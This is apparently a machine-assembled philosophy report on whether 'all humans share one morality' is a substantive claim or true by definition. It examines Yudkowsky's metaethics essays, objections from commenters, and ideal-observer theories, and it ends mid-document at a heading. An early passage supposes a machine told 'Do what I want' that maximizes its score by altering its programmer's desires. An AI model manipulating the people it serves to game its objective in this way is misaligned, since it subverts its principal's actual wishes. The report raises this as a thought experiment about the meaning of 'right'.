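# Do all humans share one morality, or is it only defined that way?

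## The claim that humans share one morality, and why it can look true by definition

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that asks what moral words mean and what, if anything, could make a moral judgment true. Moral disagreement has been a problem for the subject since antiquity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) cites the sceptic Sextus Empiricus as an early example. He observed that people disagree about what is good and bad, and concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature. People still argue about the death penalty, euthanasia, abortion and meat-eating, and societies have differed over infanticide. According to the encyclopedia, hardly anyone denies that such disagreement is widespread.

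Some thinkers nevertheless hold that all humans share one morality, meaning that one moral standard underlies every human's judgments. This report calls that the unity claim. On this view, people still disagree because they misapply the standard when they have the facts wrong or have never encountered the argument that would change their minds. Defenders of the claim usually explain it in terms of idealized humans, people as they would be with fuller information, more arguments considered and better self-knowledge. Different idealized humans converge when they arrive at the same moral standard.

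In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, published a series of essays about morality on the blog Overcoming Bias. Readers often take the essays to claim that all humans share one morality. Some complained that he had made this true by definition, so that no discovery about actual people could count against it.

### A question its owner cannot print out

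Yudkowsky came to the subject through an engineering puzzle about a programmer who builds a powerful machine and gives it the principle "Do what I want". In *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), the machine scores possible futures by how strongly the programmer desires a thing and how much of it exists. A future with 20 units of X, which he weakly desires, scores 20, while one with 30 units of Y, which he strongly desires, scores 60. At present he wants X, which is hard to get, but Y might be something as stable as iron atoms. The machine therefore gets the highest score by altering the programmer so that he strongly desires iron, and then producing it in bulk.

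The programmer would be appalled to hear of this plan, and Yudkowsky took that reaction as a clue to the meaning of "right". People do not judge a future good merely because it satisfies whatever desires they will have by then. He illustrated this with two calculators. When someone presses 2, + and 3 on the first, it computes 2 + 3, so if it malfunctions and displays 6, that is an error. When someone presses the same keys on the second, it computes whatever it is about to display. If it displays 6, then 6 is correct, and 4,000 would have been just as correct. The second calculator cannot make a mistake, because only its output determines which answer is correct.

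Yudkowsky thinks humans resemble the first calculator. Someone who wonders what is right is asking a question with its own content, which he rendered as "What will save my people? How can we all have more fun?" and so on through a very long list. They are not asking "What will I decide to do?", since any decision would answer that. The word "right" refers to the long question, or the procedure for answering it, which Yudkowsky called a fixed computation. People who use the word cannot write the question out in full, any more than a calculator can print a diagram of its own circuits.

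The philosopher Toby Ord had offered a shorter version, in which "I should X" means that I would attempt X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky rejected it because it defines "should" by what an improved person would do, while he wanted to define it by the question that person is trying to answer. Similarly, a repaired calculator's display is excellent evidence about the sum of 2 and 3, but "the sum" does not mean "what a repaired calculator displays". If somebody rewired the calculator to display 6 and called that a repair, the sum would still be 5.

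Yudkowsky's *The Meaning of Right* (2008) tests this idea with an imaginary pill that makes whoever swallows it want to kill people. Yudkowsky argued that if someone slipped you the pill, killing would not become right. You might kill, but something other than morality would be steering you. He explained this by distinguishing two kinds of function. A two-place function for "sexy" takes in a person and an object of admiration, and its result depends on that person's tastes. A one-place function takes in only the object, because one particular set of tastes is already built into it. On his account, "right" is a one-place function, so what is right does not depend on what your drugged self would want.

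Philosophers call such a word a rigid designator, meaning that it names the same thing in every possible situation we use it to describe. "Everest" is rigid because it refers to the same mountain even when we imagine that mountain a thousand metres lower. "The highest mountain on Earth" is not rigid, because in that situation it would refer to K2. On Yudkowsky's account, "right" works like "Everest". Rigidity keeps the word's reference the same when one speaker imagines different situations, but it doesn't ensure that a second speaker uses the word for the same thing. Much of the confusion about the unity claim comes from overlooking this difference.

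In Yudkowsky's view, the fixed computation includes the arguments that would sway a person who heard them, so a person's present values approximate the values they would reach. *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a later restatement of his view on the reference site Arbital, describes three ways to improve a mind and so get nearer to those values. The first is knowledge. If a friend asks for orange juice and the refrigerator holds only lemonade, you bring lemonade because your friend would ask for it if he knew what you know. The second is argument. Someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family might drop the idea after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. The third is self-knowledge. A campaigner against green shoes believes he acts from goodness of heart, but he would change his mind if he saw how much bitterness motivated him. Idealizing a person means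 imagining all three improvements carried as far as they can go.

### What Bob and Sally disagree about

The philosopher Richard Chappell thought that Yudkowsky's account could not explain moral disagreement. Suppose Bob says that abortion is wrong and Sally says that it isn't. They disagree. But if each of them uses "wrong" to refer to a private standard, Bob has said only that his standard prohibits abortion, and Sally has said only that hers allows it. Both statements may be true, so neither person has contradicted the other. Since people plainly do disagree about morality, Chappell concluded that Yudkowsky had analysed something other than morality.

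Yudkowsky's *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008) quotes the objection and answers it. He wrote that two people can disagree only if they are talking about the same subject and one of them could be wrong about it. He took the possibility of error first. Chappell had said that there was no disputing that Bob's own standard prohibits abortion, and Yudkowsky disputed it. He conceives of a standard as a compact specification with a vast output, like the Turing machine (a minimal mathematical model of a computer) that has only six states and two symbols yet writes about 4.6 × 10^1439 ones before it halts. On this view, Bob can't simply read his standard's output off like a list of opinions, and he can easily be wrong about what it prohibits.

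Bob, for instance, may falsely believe that fetuses are aware of the outside world. His concept of a person may rest on a confusion about consciousness, and he would state different principles if it were cleared up. Perhaps he has rejected his Christian upbringing as an influence, but it still affects his judgment of the case without his noticing. Or he may think that the word of God settles moral truth, and have adopted a whole set of rules that he would give up if he learned that it doesn't.

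The possibility of error does not answer Chappell's point on its own. If Sally's denial meant only that Bob had misread his own standard, she would be giving an opinion about Bob's psychology, not about abortion. Yudkowsky agreed that this would be unrealistic. He gave the two a common subject through an imaginary conversation in which Bob and Sally are far more self-conscious about their words than real people are.

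Sally first asks Bob whether he thinks most humans should be persuadable of his view on abortion. He does, and she expects that most humans would come to hold her opposing view if they had her facts and heard the arguments she has heard. Bob infers that they have a moral disagreement, since each believes that they share a frame of reference on this issue. Sally cautions that the disagreement may not be genuine, because neither of them can look inside and read off the standard, and they might be wrong to think that they mean the same thing by "right". Bob replies that the standards need not be identical. If they match to the third decimal place, or closely enough to give similar answers on abortion, he is content to say "wrong" without adding "for me". Sally agrees to treat it as one question until somebody proves otherwise, which implies that at least one of them is mistaken about abortion.

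Bob ends by saying that Sally is not entitled to that conclusion if their standards differ in a way that no argument could resolve. One of them might be like a paperclip maximizer, the imaginary machine in Yudkowsky's writings that cares only about how many paperclips exist. A paperclip maximizer and a pencil maximizer do different things without disagreeing about anything. If Bob and Sally differed in this way, they would both mistakenly believe that they disagreed.

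Chappell clarified in the comments that he had not meant to deny that people can misjudge their own standards. He had stipulated, for the sake of the example, that Bob's standard really does prohibit abortion and Sally's really does allow it. He thought the two still disagree, and that a theory that denies this has a significant drawback. This is a real drawback, and Yudkowsky knowingly accepted it. He allowed that two humans could argue about abortion for a lifetime and only talk past each other. Chappell did not, because he holds that shared standards are part of what the word "morality" means.

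### A presumption that can fail

Bob and Sally presume that they share a standard, just as two people discussing a film presume they mean the same one. The presumption is reasonable and makes the conversation possible, but it can turn out to be false. Yudkowsky also treated it this way in *The Meaning of Right*, where he wrote that there is much cause to hope for overlap between "neurologically intact" humans. Two people who argue about what is right are arguing over what they would believe if they knew every fact and had a million years to think. The overlap between those beliefs might be much greater than their present quarrel suggests, but he added, "Or it might not." His hope rested partly on biology, through his earlier argument in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* about how evolution builds complex organs.

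Arbital's wording makes the logical position plainer. For each person at a single moment, on Arbital's statement of the theory, "right" names a constant that is fixed for that person at that moment, namely the result of idealizing that person's mind. Write E for the idealizing procedure and m for the state of a mind. Bob's "right" then names E(m_Bob), and Sally's names E(m_Sally). The unity claim is the further statement that

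E(m_Bob) = E(m_Sally),

and likewise for every other pair of humans. No definition given so far delivers that equation. Whether it holds depends on what the two minds contain, and also on E. An idealizing procedure that replaced every mind with Gandhi's would make the equation true at once, and nobody would have learned anything about Bob.

Extrapolating even one person's values may not give a single result. In the comments on *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Ord raised the case of Mary, who values only her own pleasure but would come to value everyone's if she heard certain arguments, and asked Yudkowsky which of these values her "should" refers to. Yudkowsky distinguished Mary's starting question, which already includes her readiness to be moved by arguments, from the outcome of extrapolating it, and said that "should" ordinarily refers to the outcome. But he conceded that the outcome might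 not be unique, because people are not very coherent to begin with and could end up with different values if they heard the same arguments in a different order. He saw no guarantee that moral argument would lead one person to a single system of values, let alone lead everyone to the same one.

Two passages in these texts invite the opposite reading. The first is in the same exchange with Ord. Yudkowsky wrote that when a person's values change in a way that his own starting question approves, the person has "more or less by definition" stayed within the same moral frame of reference. He went on to describe that frame as something the ancient Greeks share with us and a paperclip maximizer lacks. The definition guarantees that one person who changes in this way keeps the same frame, but it guarantees that a Greek and a modern share one only if they began from the same question. Whether they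 did is a matter of fact, and Yudkowsky did not argue there that they did.

The other passage comes at the end of *The Meaning of Right*, where Yudkowsky explains why this enormous function is right. He tells the reader that when he says "that big function" and the reader says "right", they are referring to the same computation, so the full statement would be A = A. This can look like it proves from the meanings of words that humans share one morality, but it is trivially true only if we already assume that the writer and the reader have the same computation in their heads. Without that assumption, the writer's function is A, the reader's is B, and the statement becomes A = B, which may be false.

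### True Scotsmen and best teams

Readers noticed how much the claim depended on its exceptions. In a comment on *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, a reader named Virge observed that Yudkowsky seemed to attribute human moral disagreements to missing information, an inability to work through it, or defects, and that he spoke of psychopaths and non-psychopaths as two separate kinds of people. Virge asked what data supported such confidence, and wrote that the arguments about psychopaths "smack a little of a 'no true Scotsman' definition of human morality." Virge later added that a human morality that everyone would accept if they knew enough and were not defective seemed to beg the question.

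The fallacy gets its name from a stock story. A man says that no Scotsman puts sugar on his porridge. When someone mentions Angus, from Glasgow, who does, the man replies that no true Scotsman puts sugar on his porridge. His first statement was about people from Scotland, and Angus refuted it. No one can refute the second, because the man now doesn't count anyone who puts sugar on his porridge as a true Scotsman. He commits the fallacy when he presents the second statement as a defence of the first.

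The claim that all humans share one morality can be defended in the same way. If someone points to a psychopath who feels no pull towards fairness, the reply is that he is damaged and does not count. Yudkowsky went further than excluding such people. He suggested that even a psychopath shares our moral frame if, fully informed, he would choose to take a pill that made him like the rest of us. To a suspicious reader, this looks like a second way to explain away the counterexample.

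Yudkowsky's answers were milder than the charge suggests. He told Virge that he did not claim to be sure at all. Later in the thread, he denied asserting that all humans end up in the same moral frame of reference, whatever the method of extrapolation. He thought only that people usually underestimate how alike human minds are. If humans did fall into groups with different standards, he expected the divisions to follow age, sex and neurological damage rather than separate Muslims from Christians. Evidence could contradict that expectation, so he has not defined dissenters out of humanity. The phrase "neurologically intact" could still make the claim circular, though. If a neurologist can identify the damaged people without asking for their moral opinions, the hope for overlap is a hypothesis about everybody else. If refusing to share is the only symptom of damage, the claim is true by definition,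 as in the "no true Scotsman" fallacy.

The same words can thus make two quite different claims. When some people say "The best team always wins the league", they use "the best team" to mean whichever team finishes top. On this verbal reading, the sentence is true because of what its words are taken to mean, and a person who has never watched a match can know it. Other people mean the team with the most skilful players, as scouts rate them in August. On this substantive reading, the sentence is a bold claim about football that could be false given what its words mean, and one season with a lucky champion refutes it.

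The claim that humans share one morality can also be read in two ways. It is true by definition if "morality" means whatever idealized humans would agree on and anyone who disagrees doesn't count as idealized. But if the definition allows for two well-informed, clear-headed people with incompatible standards, the claim is that no such pair exists, and finding one would disprove it.

If the claim that humans share one morality is true by definition, it cannot support a prediction that people will agree. Similarly, if "the best team" means the team that finishes top, knowing that the best team will win does not help anyone choose between betting on Arsenal and Liverpool. To put this in terms of probability, let U be the claim that humans share one morality, and C the event that people agree after full information and long discussion. If U is true by definition, it holds in every possible world,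 including those where people never agree. Its probability is therefore 1, so P(C | U) = P(C), and learning U does not change the chance of agreement.

When Sally tells Bob that most humans would come to share her view if they had her facts and arguments, she is predicting how people would respond, and no definition of "morality" can make that prediction true. Yudkowsky needed such predictions too. He held that a person may argue for a value that most of humankind would reject even when fully informed, but may not build an AI that imposes it on them. This rule is useful only to someone who has grounds for predicting which values people would accept and which they would reject. Whether "all humans share one morality" provides those grounds depends on how "morality" is defined, and at least four definitions are in use.

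## What each definition of morality guarantees

S_P is the standard we get by idealizing a person P. We can picture a standard as a set of verdicts, such as "torturing someone for fun is wrong", so two people have the same standard when their sets contain the same verdicts. Four definitions of morality start from these sets, and they differ in how much of the unity claim (that all humans share one morality) they make true by definition.

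### A standard for each person

On the per-person definition, "right", as a person P uses it, names S_P. This is Yudkowsky's definition from the case of Bob and Sally, and it leaves open whether

S_P = S_Q for all humans P and Q,

which is the unity claim.

A reader's comment under *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* illustrates how two minds might come to have different standards. It describes a machine called a something maximizer. Once its owner hands it an object, the machine makes as many copies of that object as it can. If one of two identical machines receives a paperclip and the other a pencil, they will have different goals, and no fact or argument will change that. The reader suggested that human minds may also have blank spaces that experience fills in, perhaps irrevocably. The comment gives no evidence that they do, but the example shows that minds with the same design can have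 different standards, so a defender of the unity claim cannot rely on shared design alone.

### One standard for everyone

Under the single-standard definition, "morality" means the one standard that every idealized human reaches. This seems to guarantee that all humans share one morality, because everyone reaches the same standard.

Defining morality as the single standard that every idealized human reaches guarantees that there is at most one such standard, provided that idealizing a person yields only one standard. If every idealized human reaches both A and B, then idealizing Bob yields both, so A and B must be the same. But this does not show that such a standard exists. One exists only if S_P = S_Q for all P and Q, which the per-person definition left open. We have to answer that same question before we can say that morality exists under the single-standard definition.

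A stipulative definition assigns a meaning to a word, and some truths follow from that assignment alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) gives the example of "raimex", an invented word for a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. Once we adopt this definition, we know for certain that raimexes are rational. But logicians also require conservativeness, which means that a definition must not let us prove anything new that we could have stated without the new word, such as a fact about the moon. The definition of "raimex" easily meets this requirement because it doesn't imply that any raimexes exist. Defining a name requires more, because in standard logic every name has a bearer. Anyone who introduces a name as "the F" must therefore first prove that exactly one F exists.

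Suppes (1991), in *Definition II*, gave an example of what happens without that proof. He took a theory with one operation, ∘, and one axiom, x∘(y∘z) = (x∘y)∘z, which means that grouping makes no difference. Someone then proposes to define a new symbol e by the equation

x∘e = x,

so that e is the thing that leaves everything unchanged. It follows immediately that there is some y for which x∘y = x, whatever x is. That conclusion does not contain the symbol e, yet nobody could have derived it from the axiom. Addition on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on obeys the axiom, but adding any of them to 5 gives more than 5. The equation looked like a way of naming something, but it smuggled in the claim that the thing exists. Suppes therefore rejected it as a definition.

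The single-standard definition has the same fault if we adopt it before showing that idealized humans converge. We could then start from "morality is the standard that every idealized human reaches" and derive "there is a standard that every idealized human reaches". That conclusion is a claim about billions of people and does not contain the word "morality".

Anselm's argument for the existence of God has a similar problem. He defined God as that than which nothing greater can be thought. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Definitions*, this definition implies that God exists, but it is legitimate only if there is exactly one such being, so it cannot be the basis of a proof. In a logic that allows names that refer to nothing, the definition might be legitimate, but it would no longer imply that God exists. A defender of the single-standard definition of morality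 must likewise choose between a definition that is legitimate only if exactly one such standard exists and one that doesn't imply that any does.

Ordinary language contains many phrases of this kind. Russell (1905), in *On Denoting*, pointed out that a phrase can have the right form for denoting something and still denote nothing, as "the present King of France" does. Philosophers disagree about whether a sentence such as "The king of France is bald" is false. In lecture notes on Russell's theory, Cohen (2008) divides the sentence into three claims, that there is a king of France, that there is only one, and that he is bald. Russell counted the sentence as false because there is no king. As Cohen explains it, Strawson (1950), in *On Referring*, held that the sentence presupposes a king but does not assert that there is one, so without a king it is neither true nor false. PhilPapers' *Presuppositional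 Account of Descriptions* notes that many people find this plausible for the bald king but less so for "The King of France is sitting in that chair".

The single-standard definition guarantees only that if there is a standard that every idealized human reaches, all humans share it. If idealized humans do not converge, the seemingly undeniable sentence "The standard that every idealized human reaches is one that all humans share" is false on Russell's view and has no truth value on Strawson's.

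The need for exactly one standard also arises within a single person. Yudkowsky had already conceded that hearing the same arguments in a different order might lead someone to different values. Wei Dai (2011), in *Another Argument Against Eliezer's Meta-Ethics*, also asked whether the idealized Yudkowsky uses the word "right" in his own thinking. It would be odd if he never did. If he means something different by it, the actual Yudkowsky is probably mistaken about what the word means. But if he means the same thing, then saving a person is right if and only if the idealized Yudkowsky concludes that it is. Any conclusion he reached would then be correct, just as any display was correct for the calculator that computes whatever it is about to display.

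The commenter jimrandomh replied that the idealized person may consult his own verdicts along the way, as long as every such chain of questions ends. Mathematicians define powers like this, with m⁰ = 1 and mⁿ⁺¹ = mⁿ·m. Each power depends on a smaller one until we reach m⁰, so the definition is not viciously circular. This is a good reply, but it requires an idealizing procedure that ends, and jimrandomh admitted that nobody had worked out exactly what the procedure should be. The theory also seemed to depend on different procedures giving similar results, and jimrandomh doubted that this would hold for every moral question.

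### Whatever everyone has in common

The overlap definition defines morality as the verdicts that appear in every idealized human's standard, which is the intersection of all the sets S_P. This definition obeys the logicians' rule because any collection of sets has exactly one intersection. It also guarantees that all humans share morality, since each person's standard contains whatever all the standards have in common.

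Defining morality as the verdicts on which all idealized humans agree guarantees that they share it, but only because the definition allows for there being none. In the same way, two strangers both know all of their mutual friends, even if they have none. The definition leaves open how much idealized humans agree on.

The table below gives invented verdicts for four idealized people on six questions, then adds a fifth person, Victor. A dash means the people do not all agree, so the overlap contains no verdict on that question.

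| Is it wrong? | Anna | Bob | Sally | Tom | Overlap of four | Victor | Overlap of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torturing someone for fun | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Letting a child drown to keep one's shoes dry | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Breaking a promise for a small profit | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | not wrong | – |
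| Killing a murderer's brother in revenge | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | not wrong | – |
| Having an abortion | not wrong | wrong | not wrong | not wrong | – | wrong | – |
| Eating meat | wrong | not wrong | not wrong | wrong | – | not wrong | – |

The first four people share four verdicts, but only two remain when Victor joins them. Morality, on this definition, no longer includes a verdict on revenge, even though none of the four has changed their mind about it. A new person can remove verdicts from the overlap but can never add one. If a sixth person saw nothing wrong with torture or with letting the child drown, the overlap would be empty, but all six would still share morality by definition.

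The same table gives different results under the other definitions. Under the per-person definition, the claim that all humans share one morality is false even of the first four people, because Bob and Sally disagree about abortion. Under the single-standard definition, the word "morality" doesn't refer to anything.

*Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity* (Vallentyne 1995) examines definitions of a similar form. On a simple version, an act is wrong if every being of a certain sort would disapprove of it when considering it under certain conditions. If these judges are divided, the act is neither permissible nor impermissible, because either verdict requires them all to agree. Vallentyne thought a theory could be acceptable with a few such cases, even though they conflict with common sense, but he concluded that too many would make the definition implausible. In the table,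 two of the six questions fall into this middle category before Victor arrives, and four do afterwards.

So under the overlap definition, discoveries about people can show that what humans share is too small to be called morality, even though they cannot refute the sentence "all humans share morality". The number of shared verdicts only roughly measures how much humans share, because anyone can increase it by splitting one question into several, for example by asking separately about torture on each day of the week.

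### Leaving out the people who disagree

Under the filtered definition, morality is what idealized humans agree on, and anyone who dissents does not count as idealized, or as human in the relevant sense. This guarantees agreement. If Victor sees nothing wrong with killing in revenge, we conclude that something must have gone wrong with him and exclude him, which brings the overlap back to four verdicts.

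In the table, we can get agreement on all six questions by keeping Anna and Tom, who agree on everything, and removing the other three. Morality then forbids eating meat. We can also get full agreement by keeping only Sally, and then morality permits eating meat. Everyone who counts agrees in both cases, but the two moralities contradict each other. We need to have chosen a standard already to decide who the dissenters are.

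Vallentyne noted that unrestricted definitions of this kind can capture any property, such as squareness. Perfect squareness detectors would be beings who, under the right conditions, perceive all and only square things as square. An object is then square exactly when these beings would perceive it as square, but we learn nothing about squares from this. He suggested limiting the judges to beings who actually exist, or even to actual humans. That would help here, provided that nobody then excludes actual humans for giving unwanted answers.

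Chappell, who had objected to Yudkowsky's account of disagreement, faced a similar complaint in the comments on *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*. He held that morality involves standards common to all fully reasonable agents. A commenter, Carl, asked about a pencil maximizer with a superhuman understanding of human ethics. Carl argued that calling it unreasonable merely because it did not share Chappell's moral axioms would only move the problem from "moral" to "reasonable".

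Chappell replied that he took "fully reasonable" as a basic notion rather than defining it. He hypothesized that it entails certain moral norms, which were probably not his own. He pointed out that we already call some thinkers unreasonable without considering their morals, such as someone who rejects induction and expects past patterns to reverse. This is a fair defence against the charge of stipulation. But Chappell also thought that facts about reasonableness are brute and that probably no empirically specifiable procedure could ensure that people affirm the right norms. If so, two well-informed humans who cannot agree would not count against his view, because one of them might not be fully reasonable.

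### How much depends on "all"

Yudkowsky wrote that it is extreme to claim you and another human have nothing to argue about. A reader answered that it is far more extreme to claim that none of 6.5 billion humans is a stable psychopath, meaning one whom no information could persuade to take a cure for psychopathy. Another commenter pointed out that none of 6.5 billion humans is a unicorn either, so a large number alone does not make a claim implausible.

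Both comments have a point. Suppose that each idealized person has a probability of 0.999 of reaching a certain verdict, and that each reaches it independently of the others. The probability that 1,000 people all reach it is

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37.

If each person independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of dissenting, the chance that 10,000 people would all agree would be about 1 in 22,000. For eight billion people to have an even chance of unanimity, each person's chance of dissenting would have to be about 1 in 11.5 billion.

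The assumption of independence is only for illustration. Idealized humans would know the same facts and have similar brains, so their verdicts would tend to be correlated. If a single cause determined everyone's verdict, the probability that all 1,000 agreed would be 0.999, the same as for one person. The unicorn comparison works because a common cause explains why no human is a unicorn. A defender of universal agreement needs to show that an equally reliable common cause exists, not just that each person is very likely to agree.

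Yudkowsky's rule about which values an AI may impose is much easier to satisfy, because it requires only that a "supermajority of humankind" would find a value compelling if fully informed. With the same numbers as before, the probability that more than ten of the 1,000 people dissent is about 1 in 100 million.

We could similarly define morality as whatever a large enough majority of idealized humans would accept. With a threshold of two thirds, Victor could no longer remove the verdicts on promises and revenge, because four of the five people still accept them. But this would not show that all humans share one morality, because Victor's standard would still differ from the others'.

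A morality defined by majority agreement can also contradict itself. Suppose one person thinks that killing a person is always wrong, that a fetus is a person, and that killing a fetus is therefore wrong. A second agrees that killing a person is always wrong, but denies that a fetus is a person and sees nothing wrong with killing it. A third thinks that a fetus is a person, but that killing a person is sometimes permissible, including in this case. Each of them is consistent. But two of the three think killing a person is always wrong, two think a fetus is a person, and two think killing a fetus is not wrong. A morality with a two-thirds threshold would include all three claims, which cannot all be true. This can't happen with the overlap definition, because everything in the overlap belongs to each person's consistent standard. Raising the threshold makes contradictions harder to produce,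 but even at 99 per cent, a set of 100 claims can be contradictory.

### Knowing that the bar is a metre long

Rigid designation seems to offer another way to know about morality without studying people. The American philosopher Saul Kripke illustrated it with the metal bar in Paris that once served as the standard metre. Suppose someone fixes what "one metre" means by pointing to the length of the bar at a certain moment. That person knows, without measuring, that the bar is one metre long at that moment. But "one metre" names the same length in every situation we describe, so if somebody had heated the bar, it would have been longer than a metre. The person therefore knows, without evidence, something that could have been false, which philosophers call a contingent a priori truth.

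We could fix the meaning of "right" in the same way, as the standard that idealized humans actually reach. We would then know without any survey that what idealized humans converge on is right. That truth would still be contingent, because humans might have had different minds and reached a different standard. A reader's comment on Wei Dai's post made a similar point about the kilogram, which was then defined as the mass of a particular metal cylinder. The reader wrote that Yudkowsky's idealized self would not make something right by judging it right, just as cutting pieces off the cylinder would not change the mass of a kilogram.

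But fixing the meaning of a name works only if the description fits something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of introducing the name "Jack the Ripper" for the man who committed certain murders. Anyone who introduces the name this way knows without evidence that Jack the Ripper committed them "if a unique man committed the murders". If two men committed them together, the name refers to no one. Choosing a rigid name therefore doesn't show that there was a single murderer.

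We know without evidence that if idealized humans all reach one standard, that standard is right. Whether they do remains as uncertain as before. Rigidity also makes it harder to treat "right" and "what idealized humans reach" as interchangeable. According to the encyclopedia, a description fully defines a rigid name only if it picks out the same thing in every possible world. To define "right" this way, we would have to show that idealized humans could never have reached a different standard, which is a much stronger claim than that they actually converge. Kripke's method avoids this by using the description only to fix what the name refers to.

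Vallentyne considered a world in which a change in the atmosphere leads people to approve of torture. If wrongness depended on how the people in each world respond, torture would be permissible there, which he thought crazy. Rigid theories avoid this by judging every world by one fixed set of responses. But he argued that these responses only pick out some feature of acts, such as failing to maximize happiness, and that wrongness is identical with that feature. He compared this with water. We pick out water as the stuff in rivers, but that stuff is H2O, and water would still be H2O if something else flowed in the rivers. He therefore classed rigid theories as a form of objectivism, on which wrongness has no essential connection with anybody's responses.

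This weakens any guarantee of unity. If "wrong" names a feature of acts, people in other possible worlds, or in the distant future, may not respond to it at all, like the inhabitants of a planet whose rivers contain something other than water. Vallentyne's argument also doesn't show that the feature itself has much unity. He counted any combination of features as one feature, so a single word can name a very mixed collection. For example, "having a mass of exactly 2 kilograms or a speed of exactly 20 kilometres per hour" would count as one feature.

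### If there is no common standard

Suppose we idealized everyone and they did not converge. On the single-standard definition, the natural conclusion is that nothing is right or wrong. This does not mean that everything is permitted. On Russell's analysis, "Morality forbids torture" and "Morality permits torture" would both be false, just as "The king of France is bald" and "The king of France has a full head of hair" are both false because France has no king.

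Wei Dai made an objection of this kind on the forum LessWrong in 2011, before he published the argument about the idealized Yudkowsky. He pointed out that a typical human's morality might be incoherent when extrapolated. Yudkowsky's "right" would then refer to nothing, but Wei Dai thought the word should still mean something in such a world. His objection concerned a single person's values, and it applies equally to a definition that requires everyone's values to fit together.

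Part of this objection is easy to answer, because a word can have a meaning without naming anything. The Spanish explorers who searched for El Dorado knew what they were looking for, even though the golden city did not exist. The harder part is what people should do in that case. Someone who sees a child drowning still has to decide whether to pull her out, and it is hard to believe that the reason to do so would disappear if a stranger on another continent turned out to have incompatible values.

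The per-person definition avoids this by making "right" relative to the speaker. Bob's word refers to his standard and Sally's to hers, so both words can have a referent even if the standards differ, and each speaker can be right or wrong by a definite standard. One reader told Yudkowsky that if he held a different system of values, he would likewise believe it was the best he had found. Yudkowsky answered that he would instead believe, correctly, that the new system was "frooter" than the others, but "frooter" does not mean "better". Chappell's objection is that, under this definition, Bob and Sally may not be disagreeing about abortion at all.

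"Right" could also be indeterminate wherever idealized people differ. In the table, torture would be determinately wrong, but there would be no fact about whether eating meat is wrong. Anna and Bob would be talking about the same subject, but neither would be correct. This view preserves more of ordinary moral language than the claim that nothing is right, but for the reason Vallentyne gave, it becomes harder to accept as the number of undecided questions grows.

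Finally, we could say that morality is only partly shared, and that it covers just the questions on which everyone agrees. Anna's objection to eating meat would then be one of her own values, outside the common morality. Yudkowsky drew a similar distinction in the comments on *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, between the values we would enforce against other people and the rest of our values, such as a taste for pepperoni pizza. This is harder to accept for Anna's objection than for pizza, because she thinks that eating meat wrongs animals and would not regard her objection as a matter of taste. The philosophers Michael Smith, David Lewis and Frank Jackson, who tied moral or evaluative words to some form of ideal agreement, also had to say what would follow if the agreement failed.

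## What ideal-agreement theories say if agreement fails

In some courts, a verdict is by definition a decision that all twelve jurors agree on, so a divided jury has no verdict. A judge who asks what the verdict is presupposes that the jurors have agreed, and if they haven't, her question has no correct answer. If a reporter predicts that they will agree by Friday and they don't, his prediction was wrong, but the meaning of "verdict" hasn't changed.

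Philosophers who tie morality to the judgment of ideal people have given agreement all of these roles. Many of their theories fit a pattern described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Response-Dependence* (2021), on which an action has some moral property if and only if a certain subject would respond to it in a certain way in certain circumstances. Most ways of filling in the pattern are absurd. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, the wrongness of an act depends on whether J. Edgar Hoover, the former head of the FBI, would snicker at it just after waking up. With Hoover as the only judge, there is no one for him to disagree with, but a theory that appeals to more than one judge needs an account of what follows if they disagree.

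### Every ideal observer

The American philosopher Roderick Firth published *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* in 1952, and Jason Kawall describes it as perhaps the best-known explicit defence of an ideal observer theory. On Firth's analysis, to call an act wrong is to claim that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, which we can call disapproval. According to a summary from the Swiss university EPFL, this observer knows every non-moral fact and is "omnipercipient", meaning roughly that he can vividly imagine everything that anyone involved would experience. He is also disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. Firth left moral facts out of the observer's knowledge because including them would have made the definition circular.

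Firth's theory makes agreement part of the meaning of every moral sentence. When Bob says that abortion is wrong, he claims that all ideal observers would disapprove of it, and Sally denies this. They contradict each other even if their idealized selves would have different standards, because both are talking about the same observers. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends Firth's theory on these grounds, arguing that a theory can link moral truth to somebody's state of mind and still allow for genuine disagreement, as long as the link is the same for every speaker.

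The theory has a drawback when the observers are split. Suppose half of them would disapprove of abortion and half would approve. Bob's claim that abortion is wrong is then false, and Sally is correct to say that it isn't wrong. But someone who denies that abortion is right is also correct, since some observers don't approve of it. When the observers are divided about an act, it is false to claim either that the act is right or that it is wrong.

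Richard Brandt had accepted an ideal observer theory in his early work, but in 1955 he objected that observers with all of Firth's traits might still react differently. Nothing on Firth's list seems to prevent this. Suppose two observers consider the killing of a murderer's brother in revenge. Both know all the facts and vividly imagine the brother's terror and the grief of the family that wants revenge, but one is moved more by the terror and the other by the grief. Neither has a personal stake or a grudge. Each is consistent, because he gives the same verdict on every similar case, but consistency doesn't require the two observers to agree.

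Firth's remaining requirement is that the observer be normal. If that means having the usual human emotions, psychologists can study whether people with those emotions must agree about revenge, and they may find that such people can disagree. If it means reacting as most of us do, dissenters don't count, and Firth's theory becomes the filtered definition. If dissenters do count, the theory is closest to the overlap definition, on which morality is whatever all the idealized standards have in common. Each verdict the observers disagree about then drops out of morality, and Firth's definition sets no minimum for how many remain.

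Brandt later used ideal observers mainly to check whether moral judgments are correct, not to analyze what moral words mean. Disagreement among the observers is a smaller problem for this kind of theory. If a chemist's test strip turns neither red nor blue, she has no result for that sample, but her word "acid" still has a meaning. Similarly, a split among the observers would leave the question of revenge unanswered, but it wouldn't show that Bob had made a false claim about all ideal observers.

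### Lewis and the size of "we"

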